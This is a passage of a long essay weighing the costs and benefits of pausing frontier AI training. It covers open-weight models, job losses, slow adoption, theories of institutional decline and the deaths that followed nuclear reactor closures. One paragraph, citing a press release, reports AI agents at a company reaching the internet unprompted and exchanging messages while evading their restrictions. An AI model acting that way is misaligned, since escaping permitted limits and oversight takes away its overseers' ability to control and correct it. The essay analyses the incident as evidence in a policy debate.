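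Developers of open-weight models publish the files needed to run them, so nobody could recall these models, even if a developer found a dangerous flaw in one. Some were already small enough in 2023 to run on a laptop, as City Journal noted. A government could make possession a crime, as the Act would for models with precursor traits, but copies would survive on private machines and in countries that hadn't joined the pause. A pause on frontier training also wouldn't stop users from retraining open models on a modest budget, often to remove the developer's safeguards.

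Other technologies would keep advancing too, including some that use AI. The FAQs to the 2023 letter describe how researchers showed in 2022 that a model meant to generate medicines could generate new biochemical weapons. A limit set at GPT-4 would not have covered this specialised model. Progress in gene synthesis, drones and computer chips would continue, and some of it would make existing AI more dangerous or more useful.

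### Disinformation, jobs and lost gains

Manheim predicted in *Safe Stasis Fallacy* that AI-assisted disinformation would continue after a halt. The supply of false text and images almost certainly would, because models released years ago write fluent propaganda in many languages, and the open ones would stay available to anyone who wanted them. A larger supply doesn't necessarily deceive more people, because propagandists also need an audience. Social media already contained more falsehood than anyone could read before generative AI existed, and what people see depends heavily on whom they follow and what platforms promote. A pause would therefore preserve the problem, but its size is uncertain. A pause would also make it easier for platforms and journalists to identify generated content, since detection tools and watermarking schemes would no longer have to keep up with a stronger generator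 every few months.

Call centres are a useful case for studying AI's effect on jobs because chatbots can do much of the work. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in October 2026 that worldwide call-centre employment had grown for more than a decade before peaking in December 2023, and had since fallen by 5.3 percent, or about 2 percent a year. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, which suggests but doesn't prove that chatbots caused it. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who left call centres found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. In the Philippines, one of the industry's largest centres, the trade association says that contact-centre and business-process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025.

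These figures support a modest version of Manheim's prediction. Firms that haven't yet installed a chatbot could do so during a pause, so some pressure on these jobs would continue. But better models were released throughout the decline, so the total doesn't show how much of the loss would have happened if no new models had followed those of December 2023. A decline of 2 percent a year in one exposed occupation also doesn't support the much larger claim of "automation of huge parts of modern work."

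Narayanan and Kapoor mention copywriters and translators as two of the few occupations that had seen substantial job losses by the time they wrote. Manheim claims that the pressure would not ease even if the world undid five years of AI progress, but this seems to hold only for occupations that were already coming under pressure from an older technology. He was writing in early 2024, so his rollback would return AI to early 2019. Translators would get only partial relief, because they were already competing with neural machine translation, which Google had adopted in 2016. Copywriters would benefit a great deal, since no system of early 2019 could write a usable advertisement on request.

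Manheim also warned that society would lose the productivity gains that could pay for a basic income. His post makes this warning about the rollback, and it applies much less to a halt at the present level. If firms keep putting existing models to new uses, they will keep getting some of the gains and causing some of the job losses. But jobs could be lost with little gain in productivity if AI replaced workers without doing the work much more cheaply. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call such inventions "so-so" technologies. A chatbot that saves a company a little money but annoys its customers would be an example.

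The gains from existing models may be too small, though, to fund a basic income that people could live on. The August 2024 study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite implied an increase in labour productivity of between 0.125 and 0.875 percent. In an economy of about $30 trillion with 340 million people, roughly the size of the United States, that is between $110 and $770 per person per year, even if the government took all of it. Wider use has probably raised the figure since, and could raise it further during a pause, but a livable basic income would need gains many times larger. Stronger models might bring them, along with greater pressure on jobs and whatever dangers the pause was meant to avoid. Manheim is therefore right that a pause has a cost here, namely the additional gains from models that nobody builds.

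### Whether slow diffusion leaves time to adapt

Narayanan and Kapoor give a reason to think that whatever continues during a pause will continue slowly. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting them, and argue that the last two take decades for any technology with broad uses. Their main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power did little for measured productivity, because factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned whole factories around production lines. They also had to hire and train workers differently, and learned how to do so mostly by experiment.

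Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes can kill people. The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors often do because they suspect sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor expect failures like this, and the regulation that follows them, to keep adoption slow wherever the stakes are high.

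OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) makes a similar observation about the world outside hospitals. It recalls that when computers learned to converse well enough to pass the popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human, "not much about the world changed". This casts doubt on a 2023 City Journal article's prediction that society had no time to work out the questions AI raised: "We don't even have days." Society had at least three years to work on those questions, though it may not have used them well.

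The recent evidence on speed is mixed. The gap between coding activity and software releases is the kind of delay that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, since the method improved faster than the organisations around it. But the firm that ordered its developers to double their output succeeded, which suggests that a determined employer can change working habits much faster than factory owners changed their buildings. Software also needs no new wiring. Generative AI reached 40 percent of American adults within two years of its first mass-market product, while personal computers had reached 20 percent after three. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a computer cost far more to buy and that many people barely used AI, so AI adoption may have been slower. That answer was good in 2024 but has become weaker as use has grown. The essay's broader point, that having access to a tool is different from reorganising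 work around it, still seems right.

Slow diffusion helps the case for a pause in one way, by reducing the risks of waiting. Hardly anything would change during a six-month halt that would not have changed anyway, so the safe stasis fallacy would be an almost harmless approximation. The Statement on Superintelligence would allow a halt of 30 years, in which existing AI could transform offices and schools as thoroughly as electricity transformed factories, though people would have a generation to adjust.

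Narayanan and Kapoor think that the benefits and risks of AI both come mainly from deployment, so the speed at which companies invent better methods has little direct effect on either. They do not conclude that anyone should pause, and they warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Supporters of a pause reject the premise that the risks come mainly from deployment. The press release from Sanders's office describes an incident, which became known in July 2026, where more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own and exchanged tens of thousands of messages while evading the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that running agents inside a company is already a form of deployment, which its managers can regulate like any other.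 But the agents caused trouble without any hospital, factory or customer having to adopt them, so slow adoption elsewhere offered no protection.

The disagreement is therefore about which danger a pause should prevent. The pace of job losses and disinformation depends on how quickly AI is adopted, so a pause on training would change little at first. The danger from a system that escapes its developer's control can arise before anyone outside the company has used it, and a halt to training could prevent it even while the rest of society kept changing. Slow adoption gives society years to deal with the other harms, but those years are useful only if legislatures, regulators and schools still work well enough to use them.

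## Whether institutions decline when technology stands still

A 30-year pause would be of little use to a society whose regulators had stopped doing their jobs by the time it ended. Institutional erosion is a decline in how well an institution works, or in how much people trust and obey it. Scott Alexander listed decaying institutions among his fears for a century without AI, and rwallace's story of China's lost fleets appeals to a similar fear.

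Erosion counts against a pause only if institutions get worse during it and end up worse than they would have if AI had kept advancing. Most theorists of institutional decline never made that comparison, because the causes they describe operate whether or not technology is advancing.

### Organised interests and the cost of complexity

The economist Mancur Olson gave the best-known account of decline in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982). He started from the premise that people rarely organise to promote the general good. Heckelman's *Explaining the rain* explains that a group lobbying for faster economic growth pays the whole cost of the campaign but receives a small share of the benefit, whereas a group lobbying for a favour to itself keeps most of the benefit and leaves everyone else to bear most of the cost. If the members of a group earn 1 percent of national income, they bear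 roughly 1 percent of whatever a policy costs the country. A tariff that brings them $10 million therefore benefits them as long as it costs the country less than $1 billion.

Groups of this kind take a long time to form because every potential member would rather let the others do the work, so a stable country gains more of them over the decades. Econlib gives the example of steel producers who win limits on imports, which leads other industries to ask for their own. Olson called such groups distributional coalitions and drew nine implications from his theory. Marginal Revolution's *The Rise and Decline and Rise Again of Mancur Olson* (2021) reproduces four of them: the coalitions accumulate, make decisions slowly, delay the adoption of new technology and make regulation more complex. War or revolution can destroy them, and Olson used this to explain why West Germany and Japan grew so much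 faster than Britain after 1945.

Heckelman reviewed more than 50 works that tested the theory and found it "generally but certainly not universally supported". But only a handful of studies had directly tested whether interest groups accumulate with time. Most related a country's stability to its growth without examining the groups directly. The comparison with Britain also has a weakness, since countries with ruined factories can grow quickly just by rebuilding them. Rosser, in *The rise and decline of Mancur Olson's view*, adds that Britain was already becoming a poor example when the book appeared, because Margaret Thatcher's governments broke the power of many interest groups without an invasion or a revolution.

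In Olson's theory, the slow adoption of technology is a result of institutional decline. Countries would go on accumulating lobbies whether or not they paused AI. A pause would make matters worse only if new technology helps to break up these coalitions, as it sometimes does. Economists had complained about New York's taxi licences for decades before ride-hailing apps destroyed most of their value within a few years. AI might do the same to other protected trades, though the AI industry now has lobbyists too.

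In *Social complexity and sustainability* (2006), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter argues that societies solve real problems by adding officials, rules, specialists and equipment. They try the cheap solutions first, so later problems need more expensive ones, and they must also keep paying to maintain what they added before. Eventually extra spending achieves very little, and a society that spends all it has on maintaining itself has nothing left for an emergency. The process is hard to notice because each step is reasonable. The journalist Ezra Klein, quoted by Marginal Revolution, found something similar in American local government, where well-meaning officials could justify each decision they made about a parklet, a small seating area in a parking space, but still produced a result that everyone disliked.

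Tainter's main example of collapse is Rome. In 64 AD Nero reduced the silver in the denarius from 98 to 93 percent to pay for a war and for rebuilding the city after the Great Fire. Later emperors kept reducing it, and after two centuries the coin was worthless. After the empire nearly broke up in the third century, Diocletian and Constantine doubled the size of the army and raised taxes to pay for it. Peasants abandoned their land to escape the taxes. By 476 the government could no longer pay its Germanic troops, and they overthrew the last emperor in Italy. Historians have proposed many other explanations for the fall of Rome, and few would accept this one alone.

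Tainter's modern evidence is less persuasive. He measures the productivity of American health care by dividing life expectancy by the share of national income spent on health, and finds that it fell by nearly 60 percent between 1930 and 1982. Yet life expectancy rose by about 15 years over that period. The index falls whenever the share grows faster than life expectancy, and a rich country may sensibly choose to spend more of its income on health.

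His theory does, however, connect decline with technology. He believes that modern Europe avoided Rome's fate because innovation, along with energy and resources from outside the continent, sustained its growing complexity. If he is right, a halt to all innovation would be dangerous. Under a pause on training AI models, research on energy and almost everything else would continue, so the danger would depend on how much AI would have helped to sustain society's complexity.

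### Lost knowledge, slow growth and captured states

Samo Burja, who writes about how institutions rise and fail, sees the transfer of knowledge as their weak point. The people who build an institution know much that they can't put into words. Their successors inherit the offices and manuals and learn to repeat the founders' words without acquiring their skills. Burja calls this "counterfeit understanding". The institution may look healthy for years, until circumstances change and nobody in it knows why its rules exist or how to write better ones.

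Burja writes that "decay is the default", but he illustrates the process without counting how often it happens. Readers of his essay *The Succession Problem* asked for real examples of one leader handing over to another. One reader pointed out that in large organisations dozens or thousands of people share power, and none is critical to the mission.

Danny Kim and Minjae Kim tested part of the idea on companies. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, they used federal records to compare startups whose founders had died prematurely with nearly identical firms that had not lost a founder. The firms that lost a founder were about 50 percent less likely to change, much as Burja would expect. Danny Kim contrasts this with research on established organisations, where a new leader often brings renewal. Courts and parliaments are more like the established organisations,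 and they replace their members over decades, so a five-year pause would leave little time for turnover to do damage.

The economist Benjamin Friedman gave a different reason to fear stagnation in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005). He argued that people judge how well they are doing against their own past and against those around them. Rising incomes let most people do better than they used to, so they mind less about how they compare with their neighbours. If incomes stop rising, people can feel better off only by getting ahead of somebody else. They then fight politically over how income is divided, and become less generous towards immigrants and minorities and less attached to democracy. Friedman found this pattern in the history of several Western countries, but acknowledged an exception in the United States in the 1930s, when the Depression led to the New Deal.

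Friedman's mechanism depends on incomes stagnating, and a pause on AI might not cause that. Rich economies were growing before chatbots were widely known, and could keep growing by other means. Growth also doesn't guarantee healthy politics. American output per person rose over the past decade while experts' ratings of American democracy fell, although Friedman could reply that growth helps only if ordinary families feel the gains.

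Francis Fukuyama, in *Political Order and Political Decay* (2014), described two ways states go wrong. People become attached to rules and keep them after the conditions that justified them have disappeared. They also favour their relatives and friends, so well-connected families gradually turn public offices to private use and block the reforms that would stop them. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) summarises his view that institutional inertia is a product of human evolution, and contrasts it with that of the sociologist Hartmut Rosa, who blames the speed of modern technology. If Fukuyama is right, the temptation to capture the state is about as strong when technology is paused as at any other time. He doesn't regard capture as inevitable. The United States began replacing political patronage with competitive examinations for its civil service in 1883, though Fukuyama thinks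 the American state has decayed since.

### Death, rebellion and foreign intervention

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman asked whether artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, could make institutions last for millions of years. To answer this, they listed what had made governments unstable in the past.

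Foreign intervention can end a state, as the Spanish conquest ended the Aztec empire after about a century. Outsiders can also weaken a regime without an army. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. Ageing and death matter because a new leader, or a new generation of voters, may want something different. The evidence on the size of this effect is mixed. Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China, while an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. Internal rebellion succeeds either because soldiers and police join it or because they are too weak to stop it. New technology can also unsettle a state, as the printing press did by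 helping Protestantism spread.

A pause on AI would reduce this last source of instability and leave the others in place. Leaders would still die, armies mutiny and neighbours invade. But instability differs from decline. A dictator's death, for example, may greatly benefit a country, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman fear that AI could let bad rulers escape death. They also think that an institution with advanced AI could avoid changes of values more easily if it gave up economic growth and technological progress. In their account, stagnation would make it easier to preserve an institution for millions of years on Earth, although it might prevent anyone from leaving before the planet became uninhabitable.

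### Tokugawa Japan

Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns is the favourite historical example of a society that deliberately gave up a technology. Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to the island of Tanegashima in 1543, during a long Japanese civil war. Japanese smiths copied them, and within a few decades warlords were sending thousands of gunmen into battle. Tokugawa Ieyasu became shogun, or military ruler, in 1603, and his family had defeated its last serious rivals by 1615. The new government controlled gun manufacture and, as peace continued, ordered few guns. Between 1633 and 1639 it also forbade Japanese people to travel abroad and expelled the Portuguese. The Dutch became the only Europeans allowed to trade with Japan, and from 1641 they could do so only from a small artificial island at Nagasaki.

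Society kept changing under these restrictions. The shogunate required regional lords to spend alternate years in its capital, Edo (now Tokyo), where their families lived permanently as hostages. The lords sold rice to pay for the journeys and the second households, and this trade enriched the merchants of Osaka. By the eighteenth century, Osaka's rice exchange was dealing in an early form of futures contract. Edo grew to about a million people. Japan's population rose to around 30 million by the 1720s, then hardly grew for more than a century.

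The changes undermined the official ranking, which placed samurai at the top and merchants at the bottom. Samurai received fixed stipends in rice, so they became poorer whenever rice was cheap compared with other goods. Many borrowed from merchants, and some merchant families bought their way into samurai rank. In 1789 the shogunate cancelled many of its retainers' debts, which helped them briefly but made lenders more cautious. Severe famines struck in the 1780s and 1830s, and peasant protests became more frequent. In 1837 a former police official, Ōshio Heihachirō, led a revolt in Osaka that burned a large part of the city.

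Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with four American warships in July 1853, and the shogunate signed a treaty with the United States the following year. The shogunate could not keep the foreigners out, and its domestic enemies exploited this weakness. One of them, the domain of Satsuma, had been close to bankruptcy a generation earlier and had recovered partly by imposing a 250-year, interest-free repayment schedule on its creditors. Satsuma and another domain, Chōshū, had bought modern Western weapons, and they led the coalition that overthrew the shogunate in 1868.

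Historians disagree about how much Japan gave up. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) popularised the story that Japan went back to the sword, and Forethought repeats a version from Jared Diamond, in which Japan "almost completely suppressed the use of guns". David Howell, in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), showed that guns remained common in the countryside, where farmers used them against wild boar and other animals that ate their crops. On his account, people stopped using guns against each other mainly because they had stopped fighting wars. Ronald Toby has argued that Japan was never really closed, since it kept up trade and diplomacy with its Asian neighbours. Susan Hanley and Kozo Yamamura argued that living standards generally rose, contrary to the older view that rural poverty worsened.

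The case fits the weak conclusion well, because Japanese society changed a great deal while its guns hardly did. But it is poor evidence that stasis makes institutions decay. The shogunate lasted 265 years and kept the country free of major war for more than two centuries, which almost no European government of the time matched. Its finances and system of ranks did deteriorate, but growing commerce caused much of that, and the shogunate had not halted commerce. Restricting guns did more harm when outsiders arrived who had kept developing them. An AI pause could face the same problem from countries that don't take part.

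### Whether states age

The Tokugawa shogunate was only one government, and a larger sample might show whether states generally weaken with time. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) studied hundreds of premodern states using survival analysis, a method normally used to study deaths of organisms and failures of machines. They found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries and then levelled off. If states didn't age, one that had lasted 100 years would be no more likely to end in the next year than a new one.

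Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) reports that researchers found a pattern of states weakening with age in two separate databases, one with 324 states and the other with 291 polities. Washington State University, where one of the researchers works, reports that the pattern appeared in Europe, the Americas and China. Technology changed slowly in nearly all of these societies, so this is some of the best evidence that institutions can weaken without rapid technological change. But an earlier study of 42 empires found no such pattern.

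The researchers also counted many different events as the end of a state, from full collapse to the arrival of a new ruling elite, which might leave most people's lives unchanged or better. Many states ended because a neighbour conquered them. In the computer simulation described in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, 30 percent of states collapse from internal crises and other states annex the rest. The simulation assumes that internal collapse happens, so it can't confirm that ageing states weaken from within, but it suggests how large a part conquest might play.

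If states last 200 years on average, their chance of ending averages about 0.5 percent per year, or 5 percent per decade. That figure is hard to apply to modern states, because premodern governments lived on agricultural taxes and most had no regular way to replace a bad ruler without violence. Modern evidence on whether this risk rises with age is mixed. *Cliophysics*, a study of African polities since independence, finds that in some countries the risk of regime change is high at first, then flat, and then rises again, while in others it follows a different course. For companies, *The mortality of companies* cites research on Italian, Spanish and French firms whose lifespans fit a risk of death that is nearly the same at any age.

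### Measurements of democracy and trust

The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg publishes the most detailed measurements of democracy. More than 4,200 experts rate aspects of each country's politics, such as censorship or the independence of its courts, and the institute combines the ratings into an index of liberal democracy that runs from 0 to 1. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) found that 44 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2025 and 18 more democratic. The size of the global decline depends heavily on how much weight each country receives.

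| How countries count | Peak of the index | Fall from peak by 2025 | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 0.41 in 2012 | 10% | 0.8% |
| By population | 0.39 in 2003 | 30% | 1.6% |
| By size of economy | 0.60 in 2000 | 36% | 1.8% |

Democracy in the average country is back to its 1995 level, and for the average person it is back to its 1978 level. If each country counts equally, every region is still more democratic than it was 50 years ago. Measuring from the peak therefore shows a decline, although measuring from 1975 would show a rise.

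Expert ratings can also reflect the mood of the experts. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at more objective indicators, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found little sign that democracy had declined globally up to about 2020. V-Dem's researchers replied that modern autocrats often leave elections in place and weaken democracy in ways that such indicators don't measure. In the United States in 2025, for example, Nord and colleagues report that V-Dem's score for Congress's constraints on the president fell by a third in a single year, while the ratings for elections stayed stable. A fall that sudden doesn't look like the slow accumulation that Olson and Tainter describe, although slow erosion may have made it easier.

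In 1958 about three quarters of Americans told pollsters they trusted the government in Washington to do what is right always or most of the time, but in recent years only about one in five have said so. Most of the fall happened between 1964 and 1980, during the Vietnam War and the Watergate scandal. Trust recovered for a while in the 1980s and again after the attacks of September 2001. People answering this question may be judging the current president as much as the institution.

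Trust has held up better in other countries and institutions. *A Crisis of Political Trust?* (Viktor Valgarðsson and colleagues, 2025) combined 3,377 surveys from 143 countries, using a statistical model to compare answers to differently worded questions. In democracies, trust in parliaments fell by about 9 percentage points between 1990 and 2019, but trust in the police rose by about 13. In Denmark, the share of people who said most people can be trusted rose from 47 percent in 1979 to 79 percent in 2009.

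All these measurements come from decades of rapid technological change. Colour television and jet travel were becoming ordinary during the steep American fall of 1964 to 1980, and personal computers, the internet, smartphones and social media spread later. The figures therefore can't show what would have happened if technology had stood still. They can't prove that stagnation weakens institutions, and people who blame social media can read the more recent ones as evidence for slowing down. The differences between countries are more informative. Danes and Americans bought much the same devices in much the same years, but trust in other people rose in Denmark while it fell in the United States. Whatever technology contributed, national politics and institutions must explain much of the difference.

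### Institutions that lasted or recovered

Clark Kerr, a former president of the University of California, counted about 85 Western institutions that existed by 1520 and still survived in recognisable form. They included the Catholic Church, the parliaments of Iceland, Britain and the Isle of Man, several Swiss cantons and 70 universities. Burja gives an even older example, the Japanese builder Kongō Gumi, which had been in business since 578. The family that ran it adopted capable sons-in-law as apprentices and future owners, so it didn't have to depend on the talents of its own sons. But the firm ran into debt, and a larger construction company took it over in 2006.

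A list of survivors leaves out the institutions that failed, so it can't provide a survival rate. An institution can also survive without working well. Adam Smith, who studied at Oxford in the 1740s, complained that most of its professors had given up even pretending to teach. Parliament forced reforms on the university in the nineteenth century, and it is now among the best in the world. Anyone who extrapolated from Oxford's decline in Smith's time would have wrongly predicted its end.

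Whole states have recovered too. Tainter describes how the Byzantine Empire simplified itself after losing its richest provinces to Arab armies in the seventh century. The government had already halved its soldiers' pay in 616, and it halved their pay again around 659. It then gave them land to live on, which removed much of the need for tax collectors and paymasters. After 840 the empire nearly doubled in size. Greek fire, a new incendiary weapon, had helped to save Constantinople, but Tainter attributes the recovery mainly to cheaper government. In the process, cities shrank to fortified hilltops, and few people learned more than basic reading and arithmetic.

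Thatcher's reforms in Britain and the reform of the American civil service show that democracies can also repair institutions, with much less harm. Neither reform needed a new invention, though both happened during periods of rapid technological change. The theories of decline are therefore best read as describing a pressure that reformers can resist. Whether reformers will resist it during a pause depends on politics, which survival curves cannot predict.

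### How fast a decline the evidence supports

Nobody has measured a rate of decline caused by halting a technology. The nearest substitute is to assume that recent trends would continue through a pause. V-Dem's measure of liberal democracy would then fall by 4 to 9 percent over five years, depending on how countries are weighted. That would be a loss, and in some countries a serious one, but most legislatures and regulators would still be able to function.

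Over 50 years, the same rates would reduce the index by between a third and three fifths. This projection deserves very little confidence, because the index rose for much of the half-century before 2025 and a forecaster in 1995 could have projected that trend just as easily. The premodern data give some reason to expect states to weaken over a century or two, while Oxford and Byzantium give some reason to expect repairs. The evidence is compatible with severe decline, no decline, or improvement during a pause that long.

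A critic of pausing can reasonably include the 4 to 9 percent among the risks of a five-year halt. But those figures come from a period when AI was advancing quickly, so the critic should also expect, as a starting assumption, a similar decline without a halt. Only the difference between the risk with a halt and the risk without one counts against a pause, and these data don't show whether that difference is positive or negative.

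## What replaces a blocked technology: nuclear power and coal

The anti-nuclear movement, Manheim's first example, is the easiest part of his argument to test because researchers can observe what happens when a reactor shuts down, whereas nobody can observe how institutions would have fared if AI had stood still. Power companies record how much electricity their other stations generate, so economists can estimate what replaced the lost output and how much harm the replacement did.

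### How substitution works

People don't stop wanting light and heating when a government closes a reactor. Other power stations usually supply the electricity, so the closure saves lives only if those stations are less dangerous than the reactor was. Suppose a blocked technology would have supplied *Q* units of something people want and done harm *b* per unit. A substitute supplies a share *s* of those units and does harm *r* per unit. People go without the rest, which costs them *g* per unit. Blocking the technology then changes the total harm by

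*Q* × (*s* × *r* + (1 − *s*) × *g* − *b*)

and makes things worse whenever the part in brackets is greater than zero.

*Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (Kharecha and Hansen, 2013) uses death rates from earlier European research: 28.67 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal, 2.82 for natural gas and 0.074 for nuclear power. (A terawatt-hour would supply about 100,000 American homes for a year.) The rates include deaths from accidents and air pollution at every stage from mining to waste disposal. At these rates, coal is nearly 390 times as deadly as nuclear power, so closing a reactor causes more deaths than it prevents if coal replaces even 0.3 percent of its output.

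Kharecha and Hansen estimated how many more people would have died between 1971 and 2009 if fossil fuels had generated all the world's nuclear electricity. They assumed that coal would have replaced every reactor that ran at more than 65 percent of its capacity and that gas would have replaced the others, so coal would have supplied about 95 percent of the replacement electricity. They calculated 1.84 million extra deaths. Using the same method, they attributed 4,900 deaths to nuclear power. The death rate for coal could be wrong by a factor of four in either direction, so the total could be from about half a million to more than 7 million.

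The energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool and several colleagues objected that the paper treated nuclear power as the only serious alternative to fossil fuels and picked the worst estimates for coal. Kharecha and Hansen (2013), in their *Response to comment*, denied both charges, noting that they had given ranges as well as averages. The choice of substitute matters a great deal. If gas had replaced all the reactors, the same death rates would give about 180,000 extra deaths, a tenth of the headline figure. But wind and solar could not have replaced much nuclear power in those years, since renewables other than hydropower supplied only 2 percent of the world's electricity even in the 2000s. The critics have a better case about the future, because Kharecha and Hansen call their own projections of deaths up to 2050 upper limits, on the grounds that renewables could replace much of the nuclear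 power.

### What happened when reactors closed

An earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan in March 2011. Within days the German government suspended several of its reactors for three months, and the suspension became permanent. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, trained a machine-learning model on data from 2010 to 2019 to predict how much each German power station would generate each hour from demand, fuel prices and renewable supply. They used it to compare Germany as it was with a Germany that had kept the reactors running.

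Coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost output. The researchers put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) cites their figure of about 1,100 extra deaths a year, and values the benefit of avoiding accidents and nuclear waste at only $0.2 billion a year. Closing the reactors would have been worth even the lower cost only if those reactors alone would otherwise have had an accident causing €300 billion of damage about once a century. The whole world, with more than 400 reactors, has had two accidents on that scale in about 70 years.

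Renewables grew from about 17 percent of Germany's electricity in 2010 to more than half in 2023, as defenders of the phase-out can point out. Coal generation roughly halved over the same period, but it would have fallen faster if the new wind farms had replaced coal stations instead of reactors. Deschenes (2022) writes in *Out of phase* that the result holds even after allowing for the investment in renewables that the phase-out brought forward. Germany's early subsidies also helped make solar panels cheap for the rest of the world, a benefit that a study of German power stations can't measure and for which the anti-nuclear movement may deserve some credit.

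Newer estimates attribute thousands of deaths to the phase-out, but the totals differ. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, a preprint covering the 17 reactors closed since 2011, finds that Germany could have avoided 5,800 deaths and 230 million tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions. It also estimates that, without the phase-out, fossil fuels would have supplied 26.6 percent of German electricity in 2023 instead of 46.9 percent. The campaign group WePlanet, in *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, puts the number of premature deaths at 24,000. Researchers can't trace individual deaths to a particular power station, so the totals depend heavily on what they assume about the effects of pollution.

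Japan also shut down its reactors after the accident. In the first financial year afterwards, according to Kharecha and Hansen, its nuclear generation fell by 63 percent and its fossil generation rose by 26 percent. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, found that the imported fuel made electricity more expensive, so people used less of it and more of them died in very cold weather. These deaths are part of *g* in the formula, the harm from going without, and would occur even if the replacement fuel were perfectly clean.

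A 2020 Cato Institute research brief on the study attributes an estimated 1,232 deaths to the evacuation around Fukushima and projects about 130 more from radiation. It concludes that, if the findings apply to the whole country, higher electricity prices probably caused more deaths within four years than the evacuation and radiation combined. That conclusion depends on extrapolating to places the researchers didn't study. Most of the deaths attributed to the accident came from the evacuation, which was itself a precaution.

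The evidence from the Tennessee Valley covers a smaller area but allows a useful comparison between coal stations. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the US government, shut its Browns Ferry and Sequoyah nuclear plants in 1985 and kept them closed for several years. Severnini (2014), in *Nuclear Shutdown, Coal Power Generation, and Infant Health*, studied the health of babies born near the coal stations that replaced them. Coal replaced almost all the lost output, according to an account of the research on climatechange.ie, but some stations increased production much more than others. The Paradise plant in Kentucky provided almost a quarter of the increase, and particle pollution around it rose by 27 percent in 18 months.

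Birth weights in the most polluted counties fell by about 134 grams. Eagle News' *Surge in coal pollution led to smaller newborns* gives the fall as 5.4 percent, although 134 grams is closer to 4 percent of an ordinary newborn's weight. Science News' *When coal replaces a cleaner energy source, health is on the line* reports that birth weights didn't change near coal stations whose output had stayed the same, which makes another cause, such as a regional recession, less likely.

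In all three places, though, the authorities switched off reactors that were already working, and fossil-fuel stations were available to replace them immediately. An AI pause that left existing models in use would be more like a decision to stop building reactors. People would then have years to choose a substitute and might choose a better one than whatever was immediately available.

### Reactors nobody built

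The United States comes closest to that case. Palladium's *How America Lost the Atomic Age* (2023) points out that orders for new reactors had fallen to zero by 1978, a year before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. So the accident can't have started the decline, though it may have prevented a recovery.

*The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) estimates how American nuclear power would have developed without the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The paper combines data from other countries into a "synthetic control" that matches the United States before 1979, then compares the two afterwards. It estimates that without the accident the country would have about 200 more reactors today. It then uses patents to estimate how much nuclear engineering would have improved, and concludes that American reactors would be about three times as powerful.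 On these estimates, nuclear power could have supplied 94 percent of the country's electricity, replaced all its coal by 2002 and prevented 2.3 million premature deaths.

The last figure is hard to believe. A typical American reactor produces about one gigawatt, so tripling its power would give about three. France, South Korea and China all kept building reactors after 1979, and none has built one much above half that size. Poberejsky and Gex acknowledge that demand for electricity was growing too slowly to absorb all the planned reactors, that projects were running over budget, and that 40 percent of cancellations came before the accident. They reply that the accident made matters much worse, since between 1980 and 1984 utilities cancelled 32 reactors already under construction, compared with three before the accident. That is good evidence that the accident mattered, but it can't support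 an estimate of 2.3 million deaths.

If high costs stopped the reactors, it matters why they cost so much. AI Impacts reports that reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. It mainly blames safety rules that grew stricter and sometimes changed during construction, but is unsure whether activists intended this. Pielke (2026) argues in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that the rise in costs was a policy choice, because some other countries avoided it.

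But policy can't be the whole explanation. The government offered new subsidies in 2005, and according to AIER (2026), a free-market research institute, they led to four reactors. The builders abandoned two and finished the other two very late. A former director of the completed project, Vogtle in Georgia, wrote in the Washington Examiner that it was budgeted at $14 billion and cost $35 billion. When these projects began, the country had built almost no reactors for a generation, so few people had experience building them. Earlier opposition may have contributed to that loss of skill, but no study has separated its effect from those of poor management and weak demand.

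The substitute also changed over time. Coal expanded in the 1970s and 1980s, which Manheim's example depends on. Since 2000, according to Pielke, American gas generation has more than tripled while nuclear generation has stayed level. Gas is much less deadly than coal, so each missing reactor now results in fewer deaths. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *Financing the Nuclear Future* notes that demand for electricity hardly grew for most of the 2000s and 2010s. A reactor planned in the 1970s to meet rising demand might therefore not have had customers for all its power.

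Manheim's claim therefore holds up well for reactor closures but less well for reactors that were never built, because nobody knows how many of them the campaigners stopped.

### Whether opposition made nuclear power safer

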